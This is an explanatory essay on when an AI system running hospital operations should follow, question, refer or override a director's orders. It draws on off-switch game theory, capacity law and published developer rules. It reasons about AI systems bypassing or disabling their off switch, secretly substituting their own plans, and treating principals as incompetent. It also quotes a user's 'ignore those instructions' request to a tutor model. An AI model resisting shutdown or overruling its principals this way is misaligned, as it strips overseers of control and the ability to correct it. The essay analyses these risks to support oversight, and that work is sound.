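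The test makes sense, because a system that often can't explain its principal's orders may have a poor model of what she wants. But the test can't detect a missing consideration that affects none of those ten orders. Infection, for example, might matter only once a year. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience.

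### How sure the system has to be

Suppose a hospital has to choose between plans A and B, only one of which is right. The system estimates a 90% probability that A is right. The director, who is right about such choices 80% of the time, orders B.

In 1,000 cases like this, A would be right in 900 and B in 100. The director would order B in 80 of the cases where B is right and, by mistake, in 180 of the cases where A is right. So B is right in only 80 of the 260 cases where the director orders it, or about 31%. If the right plan is worth 10 points and the wrong one nothing, the system gains about 3.85 points on average by choosing A instead of following the order.

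Now suppose the system's 90% estimate was unfounded, and the two plans were equally likely to be right before the director spoke. Given the order, B is then 80% likely to be right, and choosing A loses 6 points on average. So after hearing the order, the system should choose A only if it is at least 61% sure that its original estimate was sound.

When the stakes are equal like this, the system does better to disobey only if its confidence in its own plan exceeds the director's reliability. If the director were right 95% of the time, the system should follow the order to choose B, even if it had been 90% sure of A.

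A superhuman system will often be more reliable than the person in charge, so under a rule that the more reliable party's judgment prevails, it would set aside most orders it disagrees with. When the disagreement is about facts, people can check the system's confidence against its past results. If it was 90% sure that each of its past plans would shorten hospital waits, and only half of them did, it is overconfident. People can't check its confidence this way when the disagreement is about whether short waits matter more than rested nurses.

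### Whether it would let people stop it

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when a robot would let a human switch it off. The robot has a plan but doesn't know how good the plan is for the human. It can act at once without asking her, switch itself off, or tell her the plan and wait for her to allow it or press the switch.

Suppose the robot estimates that the plan has a 60% chance of gaining 10 points for the human and a 40% chance of losing her 10. Acting at once is worth 2 points on average. A perfectly rational human would allow a good plan and stop a bad one, so waiting for her is worth 6. The robot has no reason to disable the switch, because she will press it only when that helps.

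If she judges the plan correctly 80% of the time, waiting is worth 4 points, still better than acting at once. If she is right only half the time, waiting is worth 1 point, and the robot does better by bypassing her. The same is true if she is right 80% of the time but the robot is 90% sure that its plan is good. When gains and losses are equal, the robot should wait only if the human's chance of judging correctly is higher than the robot's confidence in its plan, the same rule as in the choice between plans A and B.

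Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a more general formula for a robot whose beliefs about the plan's value follow a bell curve:

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(C)

Δ is how much better it is to wait than to take the best alternative. μ is the robot's average estimate of the plan's value, and σ² measures the robot's uncertainty about that value. E[π′] measures how much the human's willingness to allow a plan rises with the plan's value, and P(C) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting is therefore more attractive when the robot is unsure and the human tends to choose what is good for her. It is less attractive when the robot expects a large benefit or loss and she often overrules it.

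Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car has the right objective, and the toddler couldn't recognise a fault, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a large off switch.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) explains that a robot that is very unsure what people want will defer to them so much that it is of little use. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human communicates her preferences and the robot uses machine learning to estimate how much she values each outcome. If she is not fully rational, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain, and even that may not be enough.

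In the original off-switch game, the robot can learn more only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs elsewhere and then decide. A superhuman hospital system would have many other sources, including every patient's records.

Relying on uncertainty alone to keep an off switch working would therefore be risky. As the system learned more about the hospital and noticed that the director was bad at statistics, it would have less and less reason to let the director stop it. Developers could instead train it to accept shutdown from an authorised person, however competent it thinks that person is. The hospital would have to choose carefully who can use the switch, just as parents would keep such a switch away from a toddler.

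### Warning, delay, refusal, referral and substitution

Milli's robot can only obey or do something else; it can't ask a question or object. A hospital system would have more options, and they would take different amounts of control away from the director.

| Response | What the director can still do | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Go ahead at once | The director ignores it |
| Delay | Go ahead after a set time | A sound order was urgent |
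| Refusal | Ask staff or another system to do it | There may be no alternative |
| Referral to another person | Make the case to that person | That person may understand no more than the director |
| Substituting its own plan | Reverse the plan, if the director finds out in time | The system's plan is worse |

False alarms matter much more for some of these responses than for others. Suppose the director gives 2,000 orders, of which 100 are unsound. The system recognises 90 of the unsound orders but also mistakes 95 of the 1,900 sound ones for unsound. More than half of its objections are wrong, even though it judges about 95% of all orders correctly. If the system only gives warnings, each false alarm may waste a few minutes, but if it substitutes its own plans, it overrules the director on 95 sound orders.

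Delaying an order is useful when the harm would be hard to undo and the director may reconsider. The delay needs a time limit, because a system that can delay an order indefinitely can in effect refuse it. Even a short delay would be dangerous if the director had ordered more staff to respond to a train crash.

A system's refusal leaves people free to do the work another way only if they are still able to. If the system writes every schedule and nobody else remembers how, its refusal is close to a veto. The hospital also needs to decide what happens after a refusal. Keeping the last approved schedule is probably safer than having none.

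Referral is the best response to the hospital director's order. The system could send the order to a senior emergency doctor, with the expected waits for both groups of patients, and keep the old schedule until the doctor replied. The doctor would need authority from the board to stop the order and some way to check the system's figures.

Substitution could do the most good if the system is right, and it is how Milli's robot gains its advantage. It is also the hardest to correct, especially if the system doesn't report it. A director who thinks the hospital is following one plan when it is following another will draw the wrong conclusions from the results. An emergency might justify a narrow exception, such as keeping a ventilator running after someone has clearly pressed the wrong button, but people should agree on that exception beforehand.

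A system that is allowed to declare its principal incompetent has power over that principal. The principal might start wording orders to satisfy the system, or stop giving orders it is likely to reject. A system with a mistaken idea of good care will also see the people who try to correct it as incompetent, so it would be most likely to overrule them when it most needed correction.

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that it makes little sense to ask whether a system is aligned without saying for whom. A system might pursue the director's goals perfectly and report everything it does, yet still fail the patients. LaCroix therefore treats alignment mainly as a problem of governance, in which institutions have to manage conflicts between the people a system affects. The argument is persuasive when the director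 knowingly puts a promise to the board ahead of the patients. It matters less when the director has only misunderstood an average, because the director and the patients then want the same thing and a good explanation may be enough.

### Judging competence one decision at a time

Doctors already have to decide when a patient is unable to make a choice. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires them to judge this for a particular decision at a particular time. A woman with dementia may be able to decide what to eat but not whether to sell her house, and she may understand more in the morning than in the evening.

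The Act presumes that people can decide for themselves until someone shows otherwise. Others may not treat a person as incapable merely because she makes an unwise choice, or before they have taken all practicable steps to help her decide. A person lacks capacity if an impairment of, or disturbance in, her mind or brain leaves her unable to understand the relevant information, remember it for long enough, use it to reach a decision or communicate her choice.

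In 1993, an English court heard the case of a man with paranoid schizophrenia who refused to let surgeons amputate his gangrenous foot. Doctors had put his chance of surviving without the operation at about 15%. His delusions included the belief that he had been a great doctor, but the judge found that he understood what he was refusing and upheld his decision.

A similar test would partly suit the hospital director. The system would start by assuming that the director could decide, and would explain how the order would affect the sickest patients before anyone questioned the director's competence. It wouldn't treat an unusual choice as proof of incompetence. Failing to understand this order wouldn't disqualify the director from hiring nurses or choosing a new scanner.

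The legal test would not apply, however, because the director has no impairment, only a poor grasp of statistics, and the law doesn't take decisions away from people for that. The law also limits intervention partly because a patient who refuses treatment usually risks her own life. The director is risking other people's lives, so the hospital can reasonably ask for more evidence of competence. A pilot's licence is a closer comparison here, since pilots have to prove their skill before they carry passengers.

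Deciding how much the director has to understand is also difficult. Nobody could understand every detail of a superhuman schedule, so the hospital could test the director by asking what would happen to the ten sickest patients, what the average leaves out, and what result would make the director cancel the plan.

The system shouldn't judge the director's answers by itself, because it may have proposed one of the plans. A surgeon who wants to operate has a similar conflict of interest when a patient refuses, but the patient can ask for another opinion and a court can settle a dispute. The senior emergency doctor could judge the answers instead, with a right of appeal to the board.

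Some philosophers, including Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, have argued that the standard of competence should rise with the risk of the decision. The director would then not need to be tested before every routine order. But under this standard, a patient can be competent to accept a treatment but not to refuse it. A system could create the same imbalance by questioning only the orders it disagrees with. A director who approved all its plans without understanding them would never be tested, so the hospital should check some approvals too.

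Rules based on age avoid judging individuals. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced separate principles for how ChatGPT should treat users aged 13 to 17. Such rules are predictable and harder to dispute than a judgment of someone's competence. They are also crude, since some sixteen-year-olds understand a risk better than some adults do, and they don't help when the person whose competence is in doubt is an adult, such as the head of a hospital.

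### What developers have written down

AI companies have begun to publish rules for when their models should follow an order. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) ranks instructions by source. OpenAI's own rules come first, then instructions from the developer who builds a product on the model, then instructions from the user. The model should follow a user's request unless it conflicts with a higher-ranked instruction.

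OpenAI compares its model to a conscientious employee. The model may politely push back against a request that seems bad for the user, but it should respect the user's final decision. If someone seems to have made a mistake, such as leaving out the word "not", the model should check before doing anything with serious consequences. But OpenAI warns that people who have to confirm every trivial action may get into the habit of confirming everything.

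For longer tasks, OpenAI wants the model and the user to agree on a *scope of autonomy*, which sets out what the model may do, how much it may spend, when it must ask for approval and when it must stop. The model may not go beyond the scope even if it thinks that would be in the user's best interest. A hospital's scope could let the system rearrange cleaning shifts but require a doctor's approval for any change to the order in which patients are seen. However, an incompetent user may agree to a bad scope.

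In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says it doesn't want models to decide which orders to obey by asking what is good for society, because OpenAI itself would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". It also argues that greater intelligence doesn't settle how to weigh values against each other. That is a good reason not to give a model unlimited discretion, but OpenAI still has to make moral choices when it decides which harms its fixed rules cover.

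Those rules require models to avoid causing direct physical harm to people, among other things. A model might therefore refuse to make patients with suspected heart attacks wait three and a half hours, even if the director insisted. Or it might treat the order as an ordinary management decision, since hospitals always have to make some patients wait.

Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, by Askell and colleagues, Claude should similarly say when it thinks a plan is mistaken and then respect the decision of the person in charge. If a programmer wants a bug fixed in a way Claude thinks is poor, Claude can object but should still try to fix it that way. When someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only herself, Claude should generally lean towards letting her choose.

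The constitution leaves more to the model's own ethical judgment. Claude may refuse a task that it considers sufficiently unethical, as a conscientious objector would, but it should do so openly, without deception or sabotage, and it shouldn't resist legitimate attempts to correct it or shut it down. This lets it protect patients without taking over the hospital, though the director can't know in advance exactly which orders it will refuse.

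Askell and colleagues accept that people will depend on Claude for some things, as long as they would endorse this on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, but Claude should help differently if she has said she wants to improve. They also think people can reasonably rely on doctors and encyclopedias without being able to check everything they are told, provided the source is reliable and people would trust it less if that changed. But an incompetent principal may not notice when a source stops being reliable.

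OpenAI's guidance on dependence is more about relationships. The October *Model Spec* discourages behaviour that could make users isolated or emotionally reliant on the assistant, and OpenAI says it doesn't want to optimise replies for time spent in the product if that doesn't benefit users. Because a developer's instructions outrank a user's, a developer can also protect a user's skills. In one example, a developer tells the model to act as a mathematics tutor and give only hints. When the pupil tells it to ignore those instructions and solve the problem, it continues to give hints. A hospital board could set a similar rule for the director's training.

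Written rules describe how developers want models to behave, but models don't always comply. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the *Model Spec*. A hospital would need to test how the system handles unwise orders before relying on either company's document.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Limits on what a model will do give its developer some power over the customer. Anthropic and the US Department of Defense had a dispute over this power. Anthropic wanted assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

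The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic argued that the government was punishing it for its speech, and challenged the decision in court. A federal court in California sided with Anthropic over a parallel designation under a different law, but a federal appeals court left the Pentagon's designation in force.

The government's concern is reasonable up to a point. A commander who relies on an AI system needs to know that it will work, and voters can't remove a company head who changes what the system will do. But a developer also needs some influence over its models to correct faults. Anthropic wanted limits on uses that could kill people or threaten citizens' freedom, and those citizens have no say in how an agency instructs its software.

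The dispute was about who may set limits, not whether officials were competent. A military that removed every limit would depend more on its own officials to recognise a bad order, while one that accepted a developer's limits would depend partly on the judgment of a company it doesn't control.

A hospital that buys an AI system faces a smaller version of this choice. It could ask the developer to list the kinds of orders the system will refuse, and to give notice before changing the list. The board could add its own limits, such as the 90-minute maximum wait for seriously ill patients, and name the doctor who can approve an exception. The director would then know in advance which orders the system might refuse and whom to ask for a decision.
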